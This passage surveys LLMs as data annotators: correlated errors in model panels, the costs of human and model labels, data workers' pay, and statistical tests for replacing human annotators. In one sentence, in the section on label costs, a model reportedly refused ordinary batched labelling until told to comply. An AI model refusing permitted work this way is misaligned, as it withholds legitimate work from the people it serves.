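Several models can label the same items, as several people can. In *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, Liu and Hou (2026) had twelve small open models label He and colleagues' segments. The best of the twelve scored 81.6%, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4 and 46.4% for the Mechanical Turk workers.

The workers' score is misleadingly low. It is close to the result of a majority vote, but the best method of aggregating the same labels had reached 81.5%, level with the best small model. Liu and Hou also report aggregated results, which they describe as combining the models' labels with human ones. A majority vote scored 78.1%, less than the best small model alone. The best methods scored 84.0%, ahead of GPT-4 by only about 13 of the 3,177 segments. On a second dataset, they used GPT-4's labels as the gold labels, so those scores measure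 only agreement with GPT-4.

*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes using a majority vote of eleven models as a substitute for known correct labels. This relies on the models making different mistakes, but models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training afterwards. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

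Labelling errors in MMLU may account for some of this. If the gold label is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same mistake. Accurate models make fewer real mistakes, so these cases make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

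Here *k* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 of the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, and their errors were judged against the majority label from 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

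The panel of nine models scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have scored about 94%. When all nine models agreed, their answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method scored slightly lower than the panel, at 70.7%, because it treated shared errors as evidence of reliability.

Many pairs in ChaosNLI have more than one defensible answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority views. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test of which of two replies is better.

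Kohli also estimates that ten people's votes are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the ChaosNLI pairs. This suggests that people make more varied mistakes than models do, but the comparison favours people because the gold label is whatever most people chose. A mistake that most people share therefore counts as correct.

Even strong models make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies. Their average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker models makes a panel's errors more varied without necessarily improving its answers. A panel of six strong and five weak models was worth 3.8 independent votes but scored 91.5%, while the three strong models together scored 93.3%.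 On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three strong models 68.0%.

A single good model can be a better choice than a vote among several. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and often outvoted those that were right. Identifying the best model still requires a set of trusted labels.

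## What human annotation costs

Trusted labels are expensive mainly because they take people's time. A crowd worker can classify a simple item for less than ten cents, while AI companies have hired lawyers at $400 an hour. Pay rates alone are a poor guide to a dataset's total cost, which also includes platform fees, repeated labels and discarded work.

### From hourly pay to the cost of a correct label

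Let *w* be the hourly pay, *t* the hours an annotator spends on one label, and *f* the platform's fee as a share of pay. One label then costs:

w × t × (1 + f)

If a team discards a share *d* of the labels it paid for, the cost of a usable label is the average cost per label divided by (1 − *d*). Dividing the result by *a*, the share of kept labels that are correct, gives the cost of a correct label.

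Suppose crowd workers earn $12 an hour and spend 30 seconds on each label, and the platform adds a 20% fee. The team discards a quarter of the labels after quality checks, and 80% of the rest are correct.

| | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Per label | $12 × 30/3,600 × 1.2 | $0.12 |
| Per usable label | $0.12 / 0.75 | $0.16 |
| Per correct label | $0.16 / 0.80 | $0.20 |

A worker earns 10 cents per label, but each correct label costs the team 20 cents. A low cost per correct label isn't enough to make a dataset useful, because the team doesn't know which labels are correct. Someone who guesses between two labels every two seconds produces correct labels very cheaply, but the resulting dataset is worthless.

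Most datasets need several labels per item, and some need an expert to settle disputes. The full cost per item is:

k × w × t × (1 + f) / (1 − d) + q × c + F / N

Here *k* is the number of usable labels per item, *q* is the share of items that go to adjudication, and *c* is the cost of adjudicating one item. *F* is the fixed cost of writing guidelines and training annotators, which the team spreads over *N* items.

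In the example, three usable labels per item cost $0.48. With two possible labels, three votes can't tie, so the team doesn't need adjudication. Spending $1,000 on guidelines and training for 5,000 items adds $0.20 per item, for a total of $0.68. If the annotators' errors are independent, 89.6% of the majority labels are correct, and each correct one costs $0.76.

Discarded work can change which annotators are cheaper. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd labels cost $40.98 per 100 before any were discarded, but $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Students' labels cost $68.75 per 100. The study also reports $59.82 per 100 correct crowd labels, which is lower than the cost of usable ones only because it counts correct answers from workers whose labels the researchers discarded.

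The formula also shows when higher pay is worthwhile. In the example, 60% of the labels the team pays for are usable and correct. A 20% raise would pay for itself if it increased that share to 72%. Mechanical Turk workers surveyed in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) said that higher pay and bonuses made them put in more effort. One warned that extremely high pay has the opposite effect, because people rush to finish as many tasks as they can before others take them. The survey didn't measure whether better-paid labels were more accurate.

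### Prices by type of work

The lowest pay the Mechanical Turk workers said they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour, with a median of $12, well above typical earnings on the platform. Researchers using Prolific now pay similar rates. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hateful TikTok comments, paid £9 (about $12) an hour, or $0.083 per label, which implies about 25 seconds for each. *ACT as Human* (2025) assumes $0.08 an image for sorting small photographs into ten classes, so labelling 50,000 of them once would cost $4,000.

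Marking spans takes longer. Donhauser and colleagues paid about £0.41, including fees, for three crowd workers to label a restaurant-review sentence, or roughly $0.18 per worker. That is about twice the price of a TikTok label. The workers rarely marked the same words, so the labels may not have been good value.

Comparing chatbot replies can require reading two long answers and checking their claims. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British worker who evaluated replies for $15 an hour. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* reports pay of around $30 an hour on the platform run by Surge AI, a large supplier of human ratings. At these rates, if a careful comparison takes five minutes, the annotator earns $1.25 to $2.50 for one preference label, and the supplier adds its margin.

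The price of a written question depends heavily on how much of the work is included. For *QuALITY* (2021), a reading comprehension test, freelance writers received $12.50 per passage and a $1.20 bonus for each question that met three conditions: most checkers agreed with the writer's answer, most found the question clear and answerable, and most of those given only a short time to read got it wrong. Each question cost $2.10, including a 20% allowance for fees. That pays for the writing but not the checking, even though the bonuses depended on it.

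Expert work can look very cheap when a language model writes the drafts. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean legal test, GPT-4o generated the questions and answers. Legal experts then received about $75 each to revise 20 items and evaluate 60 others, which is less than a dollar per item and about $30 an hour. The hourly rate is based on the team's own estimate of the time, which works out to under two minutes per item, so slower experts would have earned less per hour.

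For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The $500,000 prize pool averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but at least 1,950 of them won no money.

People who won no prize did much of the work. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 questions went to expert reviewers. The prize pool doesn't cover the time spent on rejected questions or the time of unpaid contributors. If about a quarter of the questions were faulty, as the later corrections suggest, the prize money per sound question was closer to $270.

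OpenAI commissioned and owns most of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. To measure how well people do on such problems, Epoch AI held a contest that promised participants $150 for four and a half hours, or about $33 an hour, plus a share of $10,000 in prizes (*FrontierMath competition*). Checking the problems thoroughly by solving each one again would take 350 working days and, at $100 an hour, would cost $280,000, or $800 per problem.

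### What AI companies pay and spend

In July 2025, Mechanize, a start-up that sells training data and environments, argued that low-paid labelling was ending because AI companies now needed full-time specialists. In the TIME article *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, Perrigo (2025) agreed that most of the new money was going to expert data. But low-paid work had not disappeared. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told him that their numbers were growing and that many former labellers now checked the outputs of AI models.

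Pay varies widely. Perrigo reported that some of Meta's contractors in Kenya earned as little as $1.50 an hour for removing harmful content, and that Meta later used their work to try to automate the job. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who earned 5 to 25 cents per task. According to the same article, Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, offered $30 to $50 an hour for expertise in biology, Malay or programming.

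In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The highest figure, $1,000 an hour, comes from a newspaper-style column, Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The column also reports that Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, paid about 30,000 contractors by the hour.

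AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's count of advertisements open to US residents, found large differences in advertised pay between platforms in early December 2026. For law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour on the best-paying platform and $24 on the worst. Jobs in this broad category may differ in difficulty, and an advertised rate doesn't show how many hours a successful applicant will get.

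AI companies pay more for annotation than the contractor receives. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about two-thirds of it went to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. The customer therefore pays about $1.50 for every dollar a contractor earns. At that ratio, an hour of work by a lawyer who earns $400 an hour would cost the customer about $600.

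Much of this money buys rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria for grading a model's answers. During training, a model earns a reward for each criterion its answer meets. People in the industry told The Verge that a single rubric can easily take ten hours or more, and that a company may order tens to hundreds of thousands for one training run. A rubric that takes ten hours at $50 an hour would cost $750 with Mercor's average margin included, so 100,000 of them would cost $75 million.

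*Feeding the machine* reports a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders that AI laboratories would spend over $10 billion on data in 2025, with most of it coming from about five companies. That is hard to reconcile with the sales of three suppliers, which add up to about $3.5 billion. Scale AI reportedly expected $2 billion in 2025, Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024, and Mercor's sales were running at $500 million a year. The rest may have gone to smaller suppliers and in-house work, or the estimate may be too high.

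Spending on human annotation is growing quickly, though the total is less clear. Mercor's sales were running at $2 billion a year by June 2026, four times the rate of the previous September. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, had reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion in this business, up from $550 million.

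Companies that make language models can use them at cost, so they would have little reason to pay people for this work if the models could already do all of it. Their spending is therefore evidence that human work is still valuable to them, but not that people are better at ordinary classification, because these contracts are mostly for expert judgement that the models lack.

### What training text would cost if its writers were paid

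The largest human contribution to language models is the text they learn from, most of which companies have collected from the internet without paying. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to hire people to write that much text. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. That comes to $2.14 per thousand words, or $2.14 billion per trillion words.

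They applied this to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the results with each model's estimated training cost, which included hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. The text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training in every case, with a ratio of about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. It would have cost eight of the ten companies they examined more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three more than their entire annual revenue.

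Kandpal and Raffel deliberately set both assumptions low. Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it leaves no time for thinking, research or editing. At ten words a minute and $15 an hour, a thousand words would cost $25, nearly 12 times their estimate. They also checked their method against the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The method gives a cost of $85,560, but the 15th edition cost $32 million to produce before printing, nearly 400 times as much.

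The estimate could still be higher than what companies would really pay, because it values every word equally. Text from the internet includes advertisements, repeated passages and careless comments, and a company that had to pay for each word would leave many of them out. Several companies could also share the cost of the same text. Together, these savings would have to cut the bill 300-fold to match GPT-4's training cost. The ratio for DeepSeek-V3 is less informative, because a model that is cheap to train has a high ratio even if its text is no more valuable.

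The cost of replacing the writers' work is not necessarily the amount they are owed. Kandpal and Raffel think AI companies should pay them, and suggest royalties as an alternative to a large upfront payment. They also consider the objection that a programmer who learns from a blog post and earns a promotion owes the blogger nothing. Another objection is that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train models.

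### What a model's label costs

Companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Output tokens cost more than input tokens. For an LLM annotator, the cost per item is:

r × (T_in × p_in + T_out × p_out) + (D + V) / N

Here *r* is the number of runs per item, *T* is the number of tokens in the input or output, and *p* is the price per token. *D* is the cost of writing the guidelines and developing the prompt, and *V* is the cost of having people check a sample. As with human labels, dividing by accuracy gives the cost per correct label.

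Labelling short texts with a language model can cost very little. In *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 labelled 1,000 items for less than three cents in total, using about 88 tokens per item. Long instructions raise the cost because the model has to process them again with every request. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) therefore recommends putting several texts in each request. With 900 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens of text per item, putting 25 items in a request instead of one cuts the input from 1,000 tokens per item to 136. With large batches, however, GPT-5-nano sometimes refused to do the task until the researchers added an instruction to comply.

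The cost of labelling with a language model depends heavily on which model is used. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimates costs from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction, a 14,000-fold range. At the highest price, finding the dictionary form of every word in a collection of 100 million words would cost $28 million.

The table compares three models with the crowd workers in the earlier example. Each model labels each item once, using 1,000 input tokens. The two cheaper models produce 50 output tokens per item. GPT-5.2 Pro, a reasoning model, produces 2,000, including the reasoning before its answer, which companies also charge for. The self-hosted model costs $0.25 per million tokens, the upper end of the range that Donhauser and colleagues assume. Using a model adds fixed costs of $1,500: $1,000 for the guidelines and prompt, and $500 for people to check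 500 labels.

| Annotator | Running cost per item | Full cost per item, 5,000 items | Full cost per item, 1 million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three crowd workers | $0.48 | $0.68 | $0.481 |
| Small self-hosted model | $0.0003 | $0.30 | $0.0018 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.0013 | $0.30 | $0.0028 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.36 | $0.66 | $0.359 |

For a million items, crowd annotation costs more than 250 times as much as the self-hosted model. For 5,000 items it costs only a little over twice as much, because nearly all of the model's cost is then people's time. GPT-5.2 Pro costs about 3% less than the crowd for 5,000 items, and would cost more than the crowd if it were run three times per item.

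The restaurant-review study's cost estimates have a similar spread. A self-hosted model would be about 220 times cheaper than three crowd workers, and GPT-5.2 Pro about 1.5 times cheaper.

A self-hosted model is cheap only if its hardware is rarely idle. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) ran a fairly small Qwen model on a rented graphics processor to annotate 64 stories. This took 38 hours and cost ¥50.61 (about $7), while the most expensive commercial service cost ¥0.66 and finished in half an hour. The Qwen model also agreed with the human annotators much less often. In the larger workflow that the study recommends, people check every label. This takes about 21 of the 24 hours, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing.

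### What the prices leave out

Workers bear some of the cost of human annotation through unpaid time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that US data workers earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for it. For someone on the median pay and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week reduce the effective wage to under $12 an hour. AlgorithmWatch described a British worker who spent 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training over three months. The unpaid training reduced his effective pay from $15 an hour to $11.25, below the UK minimum wage.

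The public also bears some of the cost, since a quarter of the surveyed US workers relied on public assistance. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Some of the Kenyan workers Perrigo interviewed said they had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder as a result of viewing harmful content. A Kenyan labeller quoted by Dawn accused Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, of paying about one cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale AI replied that its hourly rates are at least the local minimum wage and that it offers workers mental-health support.

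If buyers had to cover all of this, human labels would cost more and models would look cheaper. But the price of a model's label is incomplete too, with almost nothing included for the people who wrote the training text. It may also be lower than the cost of providing the service, since AI companies were still losing money in late 2025. Those losses don't prove that the labels are subsidised, because a company can profit on each request and lose more developing its next model. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* notes that running its models on a university's own cluster would have cost more than the researchers paid.

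A subsidy would matter much more for some models than for others. In the example with 5,000 items, a tenfold increase in Claude Haiku 4.5's price would add only about one cent per item, but if GPT-5.2 Pro's price doubled, crowd workers would be cheaper than the model.

Researchers also disagree about energy. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* cites one estimate that language models use far less energy and water than people doing the same work, and a warning that larger models may use more energy than people. The comparison depends partly on which energy is counted for the human worker. The worker's computer uses electricity for the task, but the worker would need food and heating anyway. Counting food and heating makes the model look much more efficient, even though replacing the worker would not save that energy.

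## Language models and people labelling the same items

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reported that ChatGPT's labels were far cheaper and more accurate than those of crowd workers. Most later comparisons have also favoured models over individual crowd workers, but the result depends on which people take part, what they label and who sets the gold labels.

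### ChatGPT against Mechanical Turk workers

Gilardi and colleagues used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media companies moderate content. The tasks were to decide whether a text was relevant, what position it took on a US internet law, which of six topics it covered, and how it framed the issue, choosing from up to 14 options. Three political science students trained by the researchers provided the gold labels. Mechanical Turk workers and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, received the same instructions as the students.

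ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the workers' on average. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of what a worker's label cost. But its accuracy varied widely even on the simple question of relevance. It correctly labelled 83% of tweets by members of Congress, 81% of news articles about content moderation, 70% of tweets on that subject from 2020 and 2021, and only 59% of similar tweets from January 2023. The last score was low partly because ChatGPT did poorly on tweets about the suspension of particular users, and the prompt included no example of these.

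The researchers measured accuracy only on texts where two students had chosen the same label. The students agreed 79% of the time on average, so the scores leave out about a fifth of the labels, probably including many of the hardest. The researchers also scored the crowd workers' labels individually instead of combining them first. He and colleagues later found, in a comparison with GPT-4, that combining workers' labels well can close most of the gap.

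Turkopticon, an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers, soon objected to the study in *Beware the Hype* (2023), calling it "a quick experiment". In *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023) answered "Sometimes". Pangakis and colleagues (2023) warned that the quality of a model's labels depends on the task and the prompt, so researchers need to check the labels against human ones each time.

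ChatGPT's labels also varied somewhat between runs. At the default randomness setting, two runs gave the same label 91% of the time. A lower setting raised this to 97% without reducing accuracy. Two crowd workers agreed only 56% of the time, but that figure measures agreement between different people rather than the consistency of a single labeller.

### Which people the model competes with

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* shows how much the choice of human annotators matters. Models and people classified the word "they" in 174 Reddit comments as plural (a group), generic (as in "any voter who changes their mind") or singular (one specific person). More than 40 model set-ups labelled all the comments, and 73 people labelled up to 48 each.

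| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best person, on their own share of the comments | 95.7% |
| Best model, Kimi K3 with web search | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of 48 people | 86.2% |
| Seven local linguistics students, average | 80.8% |
| 20 people selected for performance, average | 78.5% |
| Crowd workers with no stated language expertise, average | 69.0% |
| Crowd workers who reported expertise in English, average | 68.5% |

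Kimi K3 had the highest score of more than 40 set-ups, and the highest of many scores tends to be partly luck. Most of the human figures are averages. A model that is right 92% of the time in the long run would typically score about two points above or below that on 174 comments. But eight set-ups scored between 89.7% and 94.5%, so luck cannot explain the whole lead over the majority vote.

The highest-scoring person may have been lucky too, since they were the best of 73 and a score of 95.7% on fewer than 50 comments means two mistakes. However, the comments were not unusually easy. Claude Opus 4.1, the highest-scoring model on the same comments, reached 89.9%, which means about three more mistakes than that person made.

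The 48 people whose labels formed the majority vote were the seven students and the 41 crowd workers who reported expertise in English. To imitate a researcher choosing good assistants, the study removed anyone who did worse than chance on comments that required looking up the surrounding discussion. It then kept the more accurate half of the rest, which left 20 people, 18 of them crowd workers.

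The selection also raised the cost of 100 usable crowd labels from $40.98 to $93.33, because it kept only 18 of the 41 workers. A rule that keeps the top half discards the other half however good they are, so the higher cost is partly due to the rule rather than to careless work. The rule also did not reliably find the best workers. It kept only two of the seven local students, although the seven as a group scored slightly higher than the workers it selected.

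### What the labels are worth as training data

Another way to compare annotators is to train systems on their labels and see which system does best. Donhauser and colleagues did this with 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Crowd workers and students labelled them in groups of three. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, labelled each sentence five times, and the researchers kept the labels that most runs produced. An expert revised the labels from an earlier version of the dataset.

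The table shows agreement within each group and the average score of four systems that were trained on that group's labels or given examples of them in a prompt. The researchers tested the systems on 924 other sentences with gold labels from two experts. All figures are F1 scores out of 100.

| Source of labels | Agreement, category and opinion | Average system score | Agreement, with marked words | Average system score |
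|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79.0 | 82.1 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Students | 63.4 | 82.2 | 50.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 97.2 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 62.5 |
| One expert | – | 82.7 | – | 65.1 |

On the simpler task, all four sources gave nearly the same result, even though Gemma's agreement was much higher and two students misread the guidelines. When annotators also had to mark words, the expert's labels were clearly the best and the crowd workers' were the worst.

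Gemma's narrow lead over the students on this harder task comes from one system, Gemma itself with labelled examples in its prompt. Without that system, Gemma's labels score 61.4, the students' 61.2 and the expert's 65.7. Some of the expert's advantage may come from following the same conventions as the experts who labelled the test sentences, since the expert had helped to prepare the original dataset and accepted most of its labels unchanged.

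A self-hosted model costs less than a hundredth as much as three crowd workers. If Gemma's labels are about as useful as the students', a team that can't afford experts could label many more sentences with Gemma than with a crowd for the same money.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of German TikTok comments, tested what happens when a team uses the savings from model labelling to buy more labels. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments for hostility towards immigrants. At least three workers labelled each of 1,200 of these comments, and the majority label became the gold label. The other 3,800 received one human label each and served as training data. GPT-5.2 labelled the same 3,800 comments and about 21,000 more.

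The researchers then trained four small language models on each set of labels. The scores below average the F1 for hostile and other comments:

| Small model | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 74.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| ModernGBERT | 72.6 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| gbert-base | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| xlm-r-base | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.2 |

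For three of the four small models, the $29 set gave better results than human labels that cost eleven times as much. The same six people provided the human training labels and the gold labels, so a system that learned any misunderstanding they shared would have scored higher for it. This makes the result stronger evidence for GPT-5.2. However, each human training label came from one person, and the workers' agreement was low (an alpha of 0.43 to 0.49), so a more careful human dataset might have done better.

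GPT-5.2's labels were also more useful when the prompt asked two separate questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. With 3,800 labels, asking two questions raised the scores by 1.8 to 5.0 points over asking a single one. The researchers had originally split the question to help human annotators, whose agreement on the single question was very low.

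Small models trained on human labels and on language-model labels had similar overall scores, but those trained on language-model labels made a larger share of their mistakes with high confidence. The share of mistakes made with more than 90% confidence was 2% to 14% for models trained on human labels, 11% to 30% for those trained on the large GPT-5.2 set, and 21% to 39% for those trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Moderation teams often send only low-confidence cases to human reviewers, who would therefore see fewer of the mistakes made by models trained on language-model labels.

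### Random and systematic errors

Random errors are equally likely on any item, while systematic errors recur on items of a particular kind, such as comments about one topic. Two equally accurate sets of labels can differ greatly in usefulness if one contains random errors and the other systematic ones.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are about border control, and that 30% of comments are hostile, both among those 100 and among the other 900. Annotator A mislabels a random 10% of the 1,000 comments. Annotator B labels every comment about border control as hostile and labels the other 900 correctly.

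| | Accuracy | Border comments labelled hostile | Other comments labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | – | 30% | 30% |
| Annotator A | 90% | 34% | 34% |
| Annotator B | 93% | 100% | 30% |

B is more accurate overall, but a researcher who wants to know whether comments about border control are more hostile than others would get the right answer from A's labels and a badly wrong one from B's.

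More labels can make up for random errors in training data but not for systematic ones. If a share *p* of careful annotators would call a comment hostile and random errors reverse a share *e* of the labels, the probability that it carries the label "hostile" is

e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as *e* is below one half, this is above 50% exactly when *p* is. A system that learns from enough of A's labels can therefore still end up on the correct side of 50%. Training it on ten times as many of B's labels would only strengthen the link it learns between border control and hostility.

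The formula may also help explain the confident mistakes. The probability can't exceed 1 − *e*, so with 10% random errors a well-calibrated system should never be more than 90% confident, whereas consistent errors don't limit confidence in this way. The larger training set may have contributed too, since the small models were trained on over six times as many labels from GPT-5.2 as from people.

In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 both behaved like Annotator B. They called comments about border control hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Splitting the question did not help with this, but it did fix another systematic difference. On comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2's rate of "hostile" labels fell from 29 points above the human rate to less than one. The border comments had a negligible effect on the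 overall scores, so a team that looked only at the overall scores would not have noticed the problem.

Human annotators also make systematic errors, like the two students who labelled every unmentioned category "neutral". But several people are less likely to share all the same habits, and their disagreements can reveal a problem. In the pronoun study, the instructions listed "everyone" and "no one" as plural. Many participants labelled them generic instead, either because the definition of "generic" seemed to fit or because these words take a singular verb. Their comments persuaded the researcher that the instructions were inconsistent, and he revised them. Models tended to follow the instructions as written, so their labels matched the gold labels more often but did not reveal the problem with the categories.

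### A test for replacing an annotator

None of these studies gives a general rule for deciding when a model is good enough. An accuracy of 70% could be poor on a task where people nearly always agree and excellent on one where they rarely do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that takes this into account by comparing the model with individual members of a group. It needs at least three people and, for most tasks, 50 to 100 items that they have labelled. It has five steps:

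1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, score the model by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. Score the absent annotator in the same way.
2. Calculate how often the model's score is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. Call these shares ρ_model and ρ_person.
3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Then test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε.
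4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators against whom the model succeeded. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, an expert matches her colleagues better than the model does on 15, the model does better on 10, and they tie on 75. Then ρ_model is 0.85 and ρ_person is 0.90. With the allowance for experts, the model has to beat 0.70, which it does by about three standard errors, so it wins against her. With the allowance for crowd workers, it would have to beat 0.80, and its lead of one standard error would not be significant.

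A model can therefore pass even if its labels are slightly worse than a person's. Calderon and colleagues intend this, because they are testing whether the model is a reasonable choice given its price. But the allowance is largest when the model is compared with experts, whose labels teams often pay for because small differences matter. Those teams could choose a smaller allowance.

The test was applied to six models from 2024, with no examples in the prompt. Two could not process images, so only the other four were tested on the last two tasks.

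| Dataset | Task | Human annotators | Models that passed | Highest winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | how two words are related | crowd workers | 2 of 6 | 0.50 |
| LGBTeen | emotional support in chatbot replies | experts | 2 of 6 | 0.75 |
| MT-Bench | which of two chatbot conversations is better | experts | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Framing | how articles present climate change | skilled | 5 of 6 | 1.00 |
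| CEBaB-A | opinions on aspects of restaurants | crowd workers | 5 of 6 | 0.90 |
| SummEval | quality of summaries | experts | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 10k Prompts | quality of prompts | skilled | 2 of 6 | 0.92 |
| CEBaB-S | star ratings of restaurant reviews | crowd workers | 6 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Lesion | features of skin lesions in photographs | skilled | 2 of 4 | 1.00 |
| KiloGram | descriptions of abstract shapes | crowd workers | 1 of 4 | 0.66 |

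In total, 25 of the 56 attempts passed. GPT-4o passed on WAX although it matched the majority label only 38% of the time, and failed on MT-Bench, where it matched the majority label 68% of the time. The people who labelled WAX agreed with one another on only a third of the items, compared with two-thirds for MT-Bench, so it was much easier for a model to match them as well as a colleague did.

Adding four labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's winning rate on SummEval from zero to 0.77 in tests with 100 items, but no prompting method was enough for MT-Bench.

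Calderon and colleagues also proved that, for tasks with a fixed list of labels, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority label. A model can therefore pass by repeating a mistake that most people make, or by ignoring a minority view, for example in preference labels. A team could also make a model look good by comparing it with careless annotators. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

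The original test requires the same people to label all or most of the items, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their program draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. By default, a model passes if the test shows that the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%.

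Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. Not every model could handle every type of data, which left 201 combinations of model and dataset. With prompts that told the model to reason step by step, 71 of them (35%) passed. The figure rose to 95 (47%) when each model used whichever prompting method worked best, but this somewhat overstates the models' performance because the researchers chose the method using the same items. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets with at least one method.

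No model passed on four of the datasets, but some of these failures were much worse than others. On Flickr8k-Expert, a set of ratings of photo captions, human alpha was 0.87 and the best model lowered it only to 0.85. On Loneliness, a text dataset, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one label in three with the best model's cut it to 0.61. The models labelled many of these items differently from people, even though people found them clear.

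One dataset, CIFAR-10H, had separate gold labels to check against. The average person labelled 94% of its small photographs correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

In simulations, a model that gave random labels began to pass the test when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. This excludes several of their own datasets, most of which contain preferences between generated images, videos or voices.

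### What decides who does better

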